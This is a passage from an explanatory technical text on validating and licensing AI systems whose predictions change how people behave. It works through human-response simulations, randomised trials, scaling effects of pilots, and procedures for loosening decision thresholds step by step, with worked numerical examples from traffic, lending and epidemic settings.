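Strategic behaviour may be even harder to reproduce. In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (2025), Yuan Gao, Dokyun Lee and colleagues had language models play a game in which two players each ask for 11 to 20 units of money and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one unit less than the other gets 20 more. The best choice depends on how far ahead a player expects the other to think. Almost none of the models and methods they tried reproduced the spread of human choices. People's responses to a policy often depend on this kind of reasoning. For example, before a closure, people may decide whether to go out by guessing how crowded the bars will be.

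The simulated experiment can also mislead, because changing one detail in the prompt can change what the language model assumes about everything the prompt leaves out. George Gui and Olivier Toubia pointed this out in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023). If the prompt gives a higher price for a product, the model may also assume that competing products cost more. In the epidemic, a prompt that mentions a strict closing rule may lead the model to assume a deadlier disease. The simulated people would then stay at home because of the disease, and the modeller would wrongly attribute this to the rule.

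AI companies have released much stronger language models since these tests, and they may do better, so a validator would have to repeat the tests with the model in use. The tests also mostly concern survey answers and short games, whereas the response to a policy can take months to develop as people learn from experience and from one another. For now, simulated people seem most useful for suggesting responses that the modeller hadn't thought of, such as the subscribers' bluff. This use doesn't require the simulation to predict the size of a response accurately.

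### Requiring safety for a whole set of behaviours

Dalrymple and colleagues propose using a set of possible human behaviours, which lets the modeller rule out behaviours that can't occur without having to predict which one will.

Constraints can bound the set of possible responses even when people's goals are unknown. If people can at most move all of next week's visits into the last open week, that week's growth factor can't exceed 3, still assuming that infections rise in proportion to visits. Evidence may then justify a smaller set. The table gives the highest number of cases at which the rule can trigger and still keep the following week's cases within 1,600.

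| Visits moved forward | Largest growth factor | Most cases in the triggering week |
|---|---|---|
| None, as in the past data | 1.5 | 1,066 |
| Up to one in five | 1.8 | 888 |
| Up to one in three | 2 | 800 |
| Any number, up to all | 3 | 533 |

To be cautious, a city that knows nothing about the response has to close its venues at half the historical model's case limit, and it will sometimes close them unnecessarily.

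The set of possible outcomes widens quickly over time. Suppose cases can multiply by any factor between 0.8 and 1.3 each week. Starting from 1,000, there could be between about 107 and 13,786 cases after ten weeks, and no fixed ten-week plan is likely to be safe across that whole range. A policy that responds to each week's case numbers does much better, because the verifier only has to cover the uncertainty between one check and the next.

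This makes safety depend on the observations, which people can also distort. Memon and colleagues cite a national study in Kenya in which 12% of people said they didn't wear masks, while direct observation found that nearly 90% didn't. Suppose that cases would grow by a factor of 1.3 a week without masks, and that this factor would be 30% lower if everyone wore one. With 88% wearing masks the factor would be about 0.96, and with 10% it would be about 1.26. An authority that believed the survey would expect cases to fall while they were growing by about a quarter each week. In simulations by Memon and colleagues, such misreporting led the authority to overestimate compliance and delayed control of the epidemic.

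The set therefore has to cover what people may report as well as what they may do. The policy can affect reporting, since people have more reason to lie about wearing masks if their answers determine whether the bars stay open. Counting masks in the street or measuring the virus in sewage gives the rule an input that is harder to distort.

A validator can start with the set the constraints allow and shrink it as evidence comes in. For the closing rule, moving the trigger from 533 cases to 800 requires good evidence that no more than a third of visits will move forward. That evidence has to come from people who knew a closure was coming, either in a city that already has such a rule or in a trial that introduces one. The city's earlier closures can't provide it because they took everyone by surprise.

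## Measuring the response before full deployment

Evidence about how people respond to a policy they know about can come from the logs of an earlier system, a simulation, a randomised trial or a partial roll-out, listed roughly in order of increasing effort and public exposure. The logs already exist, a simulation exposes nobody to the policy, and a roll-out may expose a whole city. But the sources earlier in the list need stronger assumptions about how people behave.

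### What existing logs can show

An organisation that wants to license a new system often has records from an older model that people were already responding to. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, worked out when the response can be determined from such records. The response here is the expected outcome for a person with features x if someone set the model's prediction to p, written E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = p)]. Anyone who knew this function could evaluate a new model before deployment by plugging in its predictions.

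Logs usually don't determine the function, even if they include every prediction. A deployed model usually gives the same prediction to everyone with the same features, so the log contains only one prediction for each kind of person. Suppose the bank in the loan example has records only from after it deployed its first model, which predicted 60% repayment for every borrower with a long employment history. Of these borrowers, 63% repaid. Perhaps 60% would have repaid if the prediction had been 50%, and repayment rises by 0.3 points for each point of the prediction above that. But the records fit equally well if 63% would have repaid at 50% and the prediction has no effect, or if 58% would have repaid and repayment rises by 0.5 points per point.

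Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang identify three conditions under which the log does contain the answer.

**Random predictions.** Suppose the bank randomly raises or lowers each long-history borrower's prediction by 5 points before setting the loan terms. If the response is 0.3, 61.5% of those with a prediction of 55% repay, and 64.5% of those with a prediction of 65%. Dividing the 3-point difference in repayment by the 10-point difference in predictions gives the response. The bank needs about 2,070 borrowers in each group for the difference in repayment to equal two standard errors. The result applies only to predictions that the old model sometimes made, so it doesn't show what a prediction of 75% would do. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that regulation is an obstacle to assigning interest rates at random, so the bank may not be allowed to run the test.

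A deployed model is **overparameterised** here if it is more complicated than the true relationship between features and outcomes. Suppose the outcome depends linearly on a feature x, but the model predicts x². For x = 0, 1 and 2, the predictions are 0, 1 and 4. If the outcomes are 0, 2.5 and 6, they curve upwards half as much as the predictions do. A linear relationship can't produce that curve, so the response must, with each unit of prediction adding 0.5 to the outcome. However, the same outcomes would occur with no response if the true relationship were 2x + 0.5x², so the method is only as reliable as the assumption that the true relationship is simpler than the model.

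When a model gives discrete predictions, such as "high risk" or "low risk", people just above and just below the cut-off are nearly identical but get different labels, so a jump in outcomes at the cut-off is an effect of the label. The same comparison works for licensing when a guardrail permits actions with a predicted probability of harm below 1%, provided that someone also records what happened in the refused cases. Applying the result far from the cut-off requires assuming that the label has the same effect on everyone. The comparison fails if people know where the cut-off is and can push themselves just past it.

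Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested all three conditions on census data with simulated responses. When none of the conditions held, giving a model the old predictions as an input made it worse at predicting outcomes under a new system, because it learned to copy the old predictions. When any of them held, the same input removed almost all the extra error, and even a little randomness in the predictions was enough. These simulations confirm the mathematics, but the researchers chose responses that fit the theory's assumptions, so they can't show that real people respond that way.

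All of this requires a record of the predictions that people were exposed to, which organisations seldom keep. An organisation that expects to license an AI system later can start now by logging each proposed action, the world model's prediction and whether the action went ahead. The theory also assumes that the prediction doesn't change people's features, which excludes borrowers who change their payment habits to improve a score. One person's prediction must not affect another's outcome either, which excludes most markets and nearly all traffic.

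### Simulated traffic that can react

Simulation can include interactions between people, and autonomous driving has some of the best comparisons between simulators where other road users react and ones where they don't. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes nuPlan, a simulator that uses recorded drives to test *planners*, the programs that choose a car's path. In its replay mode, the surrounding vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner does. If the human driver sped up and the planner doesn't, a recorded car may hit the planner's car from behind. In its reactive mode, the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple rule for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle in front, but pedestrians and cyclists still follow the recording.

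In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested replayed traffic in 2,636 scenes, giving the autonomous car a physically possible path that differed from the recorded one. Another vehicle collided with the car in 83.46% of the scenes. They chose scenes in which the new path would cause conflict, so this isn't an estimate for ordinary driving, but it shows that a recording can't substitute for other drivers once the car behaves differently.

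They then tested six simulators that learn how vehicles move from recordings. Researchers usually judge such a simulator by letting it control every vehicle, including the autonomous car, and comparing the result with the recording. The car then always does what the simulator predicts, so the simulator can move the other vehicles out of its way. Zhang and colleagues took control of the car away from the simulators. The table gives the results for four of the simulators, counting only collisions in which the other vehicle was at fault.

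| Simulator | Average distance from the recording | Vehicles hitting the car per scene, simulator controls the car | Vehicles hitting the car per scene, car moves independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATK | 0.80 m | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| TrajTok | 0.83 m | 0.010 | 0.141 |
| CTG | 1.94 m | 0.253 | 0.620 |
| MTR | 2.55 m | 0.078 | 0.146 |

CATK and TrajTok look about eight times as safe as MTR when they control everything, but are hardly any safer when the car moves independently. CTG stays closer to the recording than MTR does, yet its vehicles hit the car about four times as often. A good fit to past data therefore does not reliably predict how well a simulator reacts, even in eight-second scenes.

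Reactions can also change which planner looks best. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Daniel Dauner and colleagues found that learned planners were better at predicting the human driver's path, while rule-based planners were better at driving in simulation. Those two tests differ in whether the car follows the plan. Whether the other traffic reacts seemed to matter less at first, because *NAVSIM* (2024) found that replacing replayed traffic with reactive IDM traffic had little effect on how closely the two kinds of test agreed.

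Later results are more mixed. *CaRL* (2025) reports planners' scores out of 100 with replayed traffic and with IDM traffic. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, scored over 92 with both. CaRL, a planner that learns by trial and error, went from 91.3 with replayed traffic to 90.6 with IDM traffic. Diffusion Planner, which learns by imitating human drivers, fell from 90 to 83. The ranking stayed the same, but the gap between the two learned planners grew from about one point to more than seven.

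*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the IDM traffic with reactive traffic learned from recordings. In randomly chosen scenes the top four planners kept their order, but in difficult scenes the imitation learners overtook the rule-based planners.

| Planner | Type | Score with IDM traffic, difficult scenes | Score with learned traffic, difficult scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules with a learned component | 76.1 | 67.4 |
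| PDM-Closed | Rules | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 60.3 | 73.4 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that the learned traffic gives a fairer test, since it looks more like real driving and the rule-based planners had benefited from the simplicity of IDM traffic. They may be right, but PDM-Closed extends IDM, and Diffusion Planner uses the same general technique as the learned traffic, so each type of planner may just do best among vehicles that resemble it. Their evidence of realism is also mostly a comparison with recordings, and the *ReactSim-Bench* results show that matching recordings isn't enough to establish that a simulator reacts well.

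A validator should therefore run a policy against several response models that work in different ways. If the decision to license depends on which model is used, the simulations haven't settled it. Agreement between the models is more reassuring, although they may all leave out the same thing. For example, none of these driving simulators includes drivers who learn over months that autonomous cars always give way.

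### Measuring the response with a randomised trial

A randomised trial measures the response of real people without needing a model of why they respond. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, ran one on search engines. They wanted to measure *performative power*, the largest average change in people's outcomes that a platform can cause by choosing a different action:

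PP = max over a in A of the average over q of E|z₀(q) − z_a(q)|.

Here A is the set of alternative actions, q is a search, z₀(q) is the outcome under the current arrangement of results, and z_a(q) is the outcome under arrangement a. The outcome was whether the user clicked the result the search engine had originally ranked first.

The question came from a competition case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping-comparison service, partly by moving rival services down the results. The researchers didn't control Google's algorithm, so they wrote a browser extension that rearranged the results page before the user saw it. For each search, the extension randomly chose the normal page or one of six alternatives, such as swapping the first two results or hiding the advertisements. It never added anything to the page, and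 it took about 40 milliseconds, too fast for users to notice. If someone repeated a search, they got the same arrangement.

The trial ran for five months and recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 people. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues discarded the clicks from each person's first four days, when people might have behaved differently because they knew they were in a study. They also discarded clicks for which the extension couldn't reliably identify the parts of the page. This left 45,625 clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

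Google's first result normally received 43% of clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second, it received 24%, a loss of 44%. When moved down two places, it lost 27 percentage points, or more than 60% of its clicks. On the few searches that normally displayed a shopping box, the first result lost 66% of its clicks when it was moved down one place and the page also showed the box and advertisements. The Commission's investigation had found an effect of similar size in Britain for a two-place demotion, which suggests the result isn't limited to these 85 people, whom the researchers had recruited personally or by email.

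In every arrangement, whichever result came first got the most clicks on average, so the rankings were all close to performatively stable. A search engine's own click records would therefore seem to show that users agreed with its ranking, even if it had used some of the worse ones.

This trial changed the system by a known amount and measured how much behaviour changed, which the studies of mortgages and German banks did not do. It gives a lower bound on performative power, partly because it tried only small changes. Larger changes could have made the results so bad that users changed how they searched, which would have undermined the comparison between one search and the next. The Commission's investigation had to stop an experiment on Bing after a week for this reason.

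The trial suits search engines because one user's click hardly affects what another user sees. It measured only individuals' immediate responses. If Google changed its ranking permanently, websites would redesign their pages in response and users might learn to scroll further, but neither could happen in an experiment that reshuffled the page at every search.

### Why small pilots mislead

A small pilot can understate how wrong a forecast will be at full deployment, even if it measures its own participants perfectly. Suppose the traffic service sends its forecast p to a randomly chosen share s of drivers on the first road, and congestion is 0.8 − 0.5sp. If 5% of drivers receive a forecast of 0.8, congestion is 0.78 and the forecast is wrong by only 0.02. If everyone receives it, congestion is 0.4 and the forecast is wrong by 0.4. The 5% pilot diverts traffic equal to 0.02 of the road's capacity,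 well within the safety limit of 0.1. A pilot could include up to a quarter of drivers without exceeding that limit.

In this case the validator can correct the result by dividing the measured response by s, but only because each informed driver responds the same way however many others are informed. The effects on the drivers don't scale in proportion to s. Suppose the main road takes 10 + 20c minutes at congestion c, and the residential streets take 15 + 50d minutes when diverted traffic equals d. Half of the informed drivers divert when the forecast is 0.8.

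| Share of drivers informed | Average trip, informed drivers | Average trip, uninformed drivers | Average trip, all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 26.0 min | 26.0 min |
| 5% | 20.8 min | 25.6 min | 25.4 min |
| 25% | 22.0 min | 24.0 min | 23.5 min |
| 50% | 23.5 min | 22.0 min | 22.8 min |
| 100% | 26.5 min | – | 26.5 min |

In the 5% pilot, informed drivers save nearly five minutes, but informing everyone makes the average trip half a minute longer than it was without the service. Statisticians call this *interference*, meaning that what happens to one person depends on how others are treated. It also affects the comparison group, because uninformed drivers benefit when others leave the main road. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that, under interference, changing the prediction for one person is a different intervention from deploying a new model for everybody. Randomly choosing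 who receives the forecast doesn't solve the problem, because the pilot then gives an unbiased estimate of the effect of changing one person's prediction, while the validator needs to know the effect of deploying the model for everybody.

#### Many copies of one system

AI systems have a further problem that human participants have to a lesser degree. A company can run thousands of copies of one model, and these may make the same mistake at the same moment. Suppose each copy buys or sells one unit of some asset each day, with equal probability. If every pair of copies has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the net trade by N copies is

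√(N + N(N − 1)ρ).

| Number of copies | Independent (ρ = 0) | Slightly correlated (ρ = 0.01) | Identical (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 105 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,005 | 10,000 |

A pilot with ten copies would have almost no chance of distinguishing a correlation of 0.01 from none. With 10,000 copies, the same correlation makes the daily swings in their net trade ten times as large as they would be if the copies were independent. If the market can absorb a net trade of 500 units, independent copies would practically never exceed that limit, but the slightly correlated ones would exceed it on most days.

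Correlated action among copies of an AI system is one of the few scaling problems that a validator can study at little expense before deployment. The validator can give a thousand copies the same simulated market and measure how often they choose the same action. The copies should receive the range of instructions and data that real customers would give them, since identical prompts would exaggerate the correlation. The test would still miss correlation that develops through the market, for example when an initial fall in prices leads all the copies to sell.

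#### Slow adaptation

Responses may also appear only after the pilot ends. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2025) studies agents who decide whether to trust a forecast by looking at its past accuracy. In the road example, a successful pilot could then cause a later failure. With 5% of drivers following it, the forecast of 0.8 is nearly right every morning, so more drivers start to trust it. Once 60% follow it, congestion is 0.56, and the forecast is wrong by 0.24. Drivers may then stop trusting the service, which makes the forecast accurate again. A short pilot would cover only the first stage. In the paper's model, a group has to cooperate to avoid a shared loss, and searching for stable, accurate predictions was likely to produce the worst outcome for the group.

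### When the pilot group and the population respond differently

The road example assumes that pilot participants are typical drivers. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how large a model's error can be in a whole population when both the population and the sample the model learned from respond to it, possibly in different ways. One of their examples is a navigation company that tests a new model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. Classical learning theory bounds the difference between a model's error on its sample and its error in the population, but assumes that neither the sample nor the population responds to the model.

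Their bounds cover the worst case allowed by a limit on how far each group's data can shift. In that case, publishing the predictions makes them come true in the sample but pushes outcomes away from them in the population. Suppose a road would have congestion of 0.6 without a forecast, and the service publishes 0.7. If the response of drivers in the pilot area raises congestion to 0.7, the forecast looks perfect. If drivers elsewhere respond by the same amount in the opposite direction, congestion there falls to 0.5 and the forecast is wrong by 0.2. Retraining on the pilot data wouldn't help, because the model already fits those data.

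The theorem doesn't imply that this is likely. Both groups will often respond in the same direction, and then the bound is far too pessimistic. But a reversal is plausible, especially if the participants are volunteers. People who sign up to test an energy company's consumption plan may try to keep to it because they want the project to work, while other customers may resent being told when to run the washing machine.

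Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the bounds with German employment records. Job centres can use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training, and effective training then changes the outcome. In a sample of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had at least one change in their records within 14 days. Treating these changes as responses to a model, the researchers calculate with 95% confidence that the model's logarithmic loss in the population exceeds its loss on the changed sample by at most 0.3. For comparison, predicting 50% for everyone gives a loss of 0.69. About 0.29 of the 0.3 comes from the response and only 0.01 from the limited sample size, so a much larger pilot would barely improve the guarantee.

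This is an illustration rather than a test, because the records don't include predictions that job centres used. The bound also gets looser as more people in the sample respond, so a job centre that helps more of its clients by training them learns less about what its model would do elsewhere. In the theory, the model trained before anyone had responded has the best guarantee, and data from later rounds help estimate how many people respond.

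The estimate of the population's response treats the pilot like an opinion poll. If 3.02% of a large random sample respond, we can be 95% confident that less than about 3.13% of the population would. This is reasonable if each person responds independently of the others. It doesn't account for people who respond only after most of their neighbours have, or for a pilot in San Francisco that isn't a random sample of the Bay Area.

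### Trial designs that scale better

Randomising whole markets deals with much of the interference. The service randomly chooses cities rather than individual drivers, and informs everyone in the chosen cities and nobody in the others. The comparison then includes crowding on residential streets and the other effects of giving every driver the forecast. The sample is much smaller, however, because the units are now cities. If unrelated changes in congestion have a standard deviation of 0.05 across cities, a trial with ten informed and ten uninformed cities has a standard error of about 0.022 for the difference between the two groups. That is precise enough to detect the effect of 0.4 on the first road, but the trial could easily miss an effect of 0.03.

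The markets also have to be separate. Drivers rarely commute between distant cities, but lenders and traders operate in many places, so an AI system that affects mortgage rates in one region may move lending to another. If there is only one market, the validator can randomly switch the policy on and off from week to week. This only works for responses that appear and fade within a few days.

Varying the share of people treated shows how the effect changes with scale. In the road example, the service could inform 5% of drivers in some cities, 25% in others and 50% in others, choosing the drivers at random within each city. Comparing informed and uninformed drivers in the same city measures the advantage of having the forecast, and comparing uninformed drivers across cities measures the effect of other drivers having it. At 50%, the informed drivers are already slower than the uninformed ones,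 which a 5% pilot could not reveal.

The prediction for full deployment depends on which shares of drivers are informed in the trials. A straight line through the averages for all drivers at 5% and 25% would predict a trip of about 16.5 minutes with everyone informed, which is ten minutes too short. Adding the 50% result and fitting a curve gives the correct 26.5 minutes, but only because travel times in this example follow exactly that kind of curve. The only way to get direct evidence about informing everyone is to do it in one city and accept the possible harm there. For an AI system, a full-scale trial should also run as many copies per customer as the final deployment would.

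Longer trials capture more of a slow adaptation, and repeated measurements can indicate whether the response is nearly complete. Suppose congestion falls by 0.040 in the first month, a further 0.036 in the second and 0.0324 in the third. Each fall is 90% of the one before, so if the pattern continues the total will be 0.04/(1 − 0.9), or 0.4, of which only 0.108 has occurred by the end of the third month. Small measurement errors can change this projection a lot. If the second fall were measured as 0.032 instead of 0.036, a projection from the first two months alone would be 0.2, half as large. It is safer to keep a few cities in the trial until the changes have become small.

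Even a long trial will miss the changes that people make only if they expect a policy to last. The company that thinks a regulator will soon withdraw a licence, for example, won't make them. To measure those changes, the service would have to promise at least some cities that it will stay for years, and keep the promise even if the results are disappointing.

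## Bounding the risk and extending authority in steps

Trials reduce the uncertainty about how people will respond to an AI system but don't remove it, so a validator has to decide how much the system may do in the meantime. A formal proof doesn't avoid this problem. Under the (1 − q)ⁿ bound from Dalrymple and colleagues, a world model with an error rate q of 0.0001 per step gives a 90.5% guarantee over 1,000 steps. If people respond in a way that raises the error rate to the 0.001 used earlier, the guarantee falls to about 37%, even though the proof hasn't changed.

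Evidence that q is low enough is hard to get. A 90% guarantee over 1,000 steps requires q to be no more than about 0.000105. Even if the model makes no errors, a validator needs to observe about 28,400 steps to be 95% confident that q is that low, assuming that errors at different steps are independent. Those steps must be observed after the policy is in force and people have adjusted to it, so nobody can collect them before licensing the policy.

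A second safeguard may help less than it seems to. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the failure rates of redundant components multiply if they fail independently. Suppose every action needs the approval of two world models, each wrong at one step in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong at only one step in a million, and 1,000 steps would be safe with probability 99.9%. But two models fitted to the same historical data will both miss a response that doesn't appear in that data.

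A validator can also grant a shorter licence. With q = 0.001, a licence for 100 steps brings the figure back to 90.5%. But ten such licences in a row carry the same total risk as one licence for 1,000 steps, unless the validator uses the results of each to decide whether to grant the next.

### Loosening a threshold step by step

*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure for extending authority in this way when a single threshold λ controls how cautious the system is. In its main example, a bank automatically accepts a credit application if a model's predicted probability of serious late payment is at most 1 − λ, and otherwise sends it to a human reviewer. The loss is 1 for each automatically accepted applicant who later pays seriously late and 0 for everyone else, and the bank sets a limit α on the average loss. A guardrail that permits an AI system's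 actions when the predicted probability of harm is low enough uses the same kind of threshold.

1. Start at a threshold where the loss is zero whatever people do, such as accepting nobody automatically.
2. Collect n cases under the current threshold.
3. For each looser threshold, calculate the average loss it would have had on those cases. Add a margin c for sampling error, and a guard against the response equal to τ times the distance between the two thresholds.
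4. Move to the loosest threshold for which this total is at most α, and return to step 2. Stop when a move is smaller than a minimum set in advance.

The bank may therefore move from λ to a looser threshold λ′ only if

loss of λ′ on the current data + c + τ(λ − λ′) ≤ α.

The guard works because of a bound on sensitivity, which Li and colleagues write as γ. Their version counts only changes in the data that affect the loss. Moving from λ to λ′ can raise the loss calculated from the current data by at most γ(λ − λ′). If τ is at least γ, the bank has already allowed for that increase.

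Li and colleagues prove that three guarantees hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, where the bank chooses δ:

- On the data collected just before each move, the new threshold's loss is within α.
- Every threshold the bank uses keeps the loss within α on the data that this threshold itself produces.
- The final threshold isn't needlessly strict, because its loss is at least α − Δα for a tolerance Δα chosen in advance.

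The proof assumes that tightening the threshold never increases the loss in any individual case, that the loss changes continuously with the threshold, and that γ is finite and no larger than τ. The bank also needs enough data for its chosen tolerance, or the procedure stays at its starting point.

Suppose α = 0.30, n = 2,000 and δ = 0.1, and the procedure takes at most 100 rounds. Dividing δ by the number of rounds gives 0.001. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent losses between 0 and 1, then gives a margin of √(ln(2/0.001)/4,000), or 0.044. Subtracting this from α leaves 0.256. If the loss on the initial data rises by 0.2 per unit of loosening and τ = 1.4, each unit uses 0.2 + 1.4 = 1.6, so the bank can take a step of 0.256/1.6 = 0.16. With τ = 3, the step is only 0.08.

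The later steps depend on how people respond. Suppose that once the bank has loosened its threshold by x, the loss from loosening it by y would be y(0.2 + 0.5x), because more risky applicants apply as acceptance gets easier. The sensitivity γ is then 0.5. The table ignores sampling error in the measured losses and uses a minimum step of 0.01.

| Round | Total loosening, τ = 1.4 | Actual loss | Total loosening, τ = 3 | Actual loss |
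|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Last | 0.53 (round 8) | 0.25 | 0.51 (round 13) | 0.23 |

Without the guard, the bank would have calculated from the initial data that it could loosen the threshold by a full unit, since 0.2 plus the margin of 0.044 is within the limit. The actual loss would have been 0.7.

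More than doubling τ means the bank takes five more rounds and ends with a slightly stricter threshold. Setting τ too low can be much worse. With τ = 0.2, the bank's initial step would be 0.64 and its loss would be 0.33, which is already over the limit. If γ is uncertain, it is therefore better to set τ too high than too low.

### The credit-scoring test

Li and colleagues tested the procedure on about 150,000 real credit records, of which about 10,000 ended in serious late payment. In the simulated response, applicants lowered their predicted risk by 0.3 whenever this was enough to get accepted, without changing their actual chance of paying late. The tests used a sample with similar numbers of good and bad payers, a limit of 0.30, a tolerance of 0.082, δ = 0.1 and 2,000 applicants per round. Li and colleagues based the margin on the central limit theorem, which made it narrower than Hoeffding's.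 With Hoeffding's margin and a τ large enough for the guarantee, the procedure could not have left its starting point at so small a tolerance.

They calculated that γ was at most 1.38. The final loss stayed within the limit when τ was above 1.38, as the theorem predicts, but also when τ was 0.5, 0.8 or 1. As τ was lowered further, the failure rate rose above the permitted 10% somewhere between 0.5 and 0.2, so the calculated bound was probably several times larger than necessary.

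A limit on the average loss can still allow rare but severe losses, so Li and colleagues also tested a version that limits the average loss over the worst 10% of cases. They kept the original proportion of bad payers, 6.4%, and gave each late payment a random cost. Averaging over only a tenth of the cases makes the guard ten times as large for a given γ. Here γ was at most 0.205, so the guarantee required τ to be at least 2.05, and each round needed 10,000 applicants. The procedure again stayed within its limit.

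These results confirm that the mathematics works on realistic data. However, Li and colleagues could calculate γ only because they had written the response themselves. A real bank would have to get it from another source.

### Where a bound on the response can come from

γ has to hold between every pair of thresholds the system might use, so measuring the average response isn't enough. A pilot also covers only the range tested.

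Existing records can supply part of the bound. In the credit simulation, a small change in the threshold affects only applicants whose scores are near the point where changing their scores becomes worthwhile. Li and colleagues therefore multiplied the share of bad payers, 0.432, by the highest density of their scores, 3.20, to get 1.38. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) gives a similar calculation for a bank whose loans change borrowers' chances of repaying. The sensitivity is the effect of a loan on the probability of repayment, multiplied by the highest density of applicants' scores. If a loan changes that probability by 10 percentage points and no score interval of width 0.01 contains more than 3% of applicants, the sensitivity is at most 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The bank can get the density from its records, but it needs a trial to measure the effect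 of a loan. The density may also rise after deployment, as applicants who learn the threshold change their scores to fall just past it.

People change what a model measures less when doing so costs more. In a simple model by Mahrous and Di Pietro, the sensitivity of their response is inversely proportional to this cost. A validator could therefore find out what it costs to improve a score without improving the outcome. But that cost may fall later, for example if someone starts selling a way to do it.

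Physical constraints give the most dependable bounds. Suppose the traffic service from earlier sends its forecast of 0.8 to a share s of drivers, and the traffic that diverts must not exceed 0.1 of the road's capacity. If every informed driver diverts, the diverted traffic is 0.8s, and it cannot be more than that. The service can therefore set τ = 0.8 without knowing drivers' habits, and start by informing 0.1/0.8 = 12.5% of drivers.

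On the first road, half of the informed drivers divert, using up 0.05 of the limit. The remaining 0.05 lets the service inform another 6.25% of drivers, bringing the total to 18.75%. The next step takes it to about 21.9%, and the total approaches 25%, the largest share the limit allows. The second road is the only river crossing, so nobody can divert, and the service can add 12.5% at each step and inform everyone after eight steps. The procedure ends up treating each road correctly even though the two have the same past. It assumes that drivers who already have the forecast don't start diverting because others have received it.

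Sometimes a validator knows only that the parameters of the response lie within certain intervals. The 2025 paper *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* proves a limit for such cases. For any learning method, some response within those intervals can leave an excess error roughly proportional to their total width, and more data from before deployment can't remove it.

### Where small steps fail

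Small steps don't protect against a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose applicants don't respond until the bank has loosened its threshold by 0.25, when a fraud ring notices and adds 0.5 to the loss. With τ = 1.4, the bank loosens its threshold by 0.16 and observes no response. It then moves to 0.30, and the loss jumps to 0.56. The guard had allowed only about 0.20 for the response to that move. A larger τ would delay the jump, but the bank still couldn't predict it from the data. Bank runs and other panics also involve sudden jumps, so no finite γ describes them.

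The procedure also fails when responses are slow, because the guarantee assumes that the data already reflect the current threshold. Suppose that in the earlier example only 10% of the remaining response arrives each month and the bank moves its threshold monthly. With τ = 1.4, the bank stops after nine rounds, having loosened the threshold by 0.70. The loss looks acceptable the following month, at 0.26, but it passes 0.30 in the fifth month and eventually reaches 0.38, even though the bank changes nothing further. Waiting for 90% of the response before each move would take 22 months per move, or nearly 15 years for the eight moves in the table.

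Getting the data can also be difficult. To calculate the loss from a looser threshold, the bank has to know what happened to applicants the current threshold didn't accept automatically. Human reviewers will have lent to some of them, but probably to the safer ones. An AI system that starts without permission to act produces no records of what its actions do. People could carry out some of the actions it proposes, but others may respond differently to a person than to an AI system.

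Lower limits require many more cases. With 2,000 cases, Hoeffding's margin is 0.044, so the procedure can't certify any limit below that. A limit of 0.001 would take at least 3.8 million cases per round. An exact calculation needs only about 6,900 if no violations occur, but that is still a lot for an AI system that makes a few large decisions a year.

Some systems have no safe starting point. A bank can safely start by accepting no applicants automatically, but an AI system that decides when to close venues in an epidemic can't safely start by doing nothing, because cases will grow. In the epidemic case, tightening the threshold can increase the harm, which breaks another assumption of the proof.

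Irreversible actions are the hardest case. The procedure limits an average, so α = 0.30 allows up to 600 bad outcomes among 2,000 cases. A bank may be able to absorb 600 late payers, but some harms are unacceptable even once. Some actions also can't be tried on a small group first. If an AI system tells 1% of a bank's depositors that the bank is insolvent, the rest will soon hear about it.

A validator can't learn the response to an irreversible action by trying it, so the validator has to bound the risk beforehand. One option is to require that the action be safe under every behaviour that physical or financial constraints allow. Without such a bound, it is sensible to refuse a licence for the irreversible action while still licensing reversible ones. The validator may be able to try a reversible version, such as closing a road for a month instead of permanently, but this won't show the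 changes people make only when they expect a policy to last.

### Margins for a range of possible responses

Other methods set a margin wide enough to cover many possible responses at once, rather than loosening limits gradually. Several are based on *conformal prediction*, which turns past errors into a range for the next outcome. To get a range that contains the outcome 90% of the time, a forecaster can sort 999 past errors by size and use the 900th smallest as the margin. This works for any pattern of errors, as long as the new case comes from the same distribution as the old ones.

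*Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2024) drops that condition for the information people supply about themselves. The forecaster specifies how people might alter that information, from not at all to whatever benefits them most, and chooses an error margin that works in every case. Suppose a lender predicts how much borrowers can repay each month, and 90% of its past predictions were within 50 dollars of the truth. If applicants can overstate their income by up to 400 dollars, and the prediction rises by 10 cents for each dollar of stated income, overstatement adds at most 40 dollars to the error. A margin of 90 dollars should therefore still cover at least 90% of applicants, even if they all overstate their income by the full 400 dollars.

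The coverage guarantee remains strong even if the class only approximately includes the real response. But the margin is unnecessarily wide if few people overstate their income. It also covers only changes to the model's inputs, so the 90 dollars may not be enough if the loan itself makes borrowers less able to repay.

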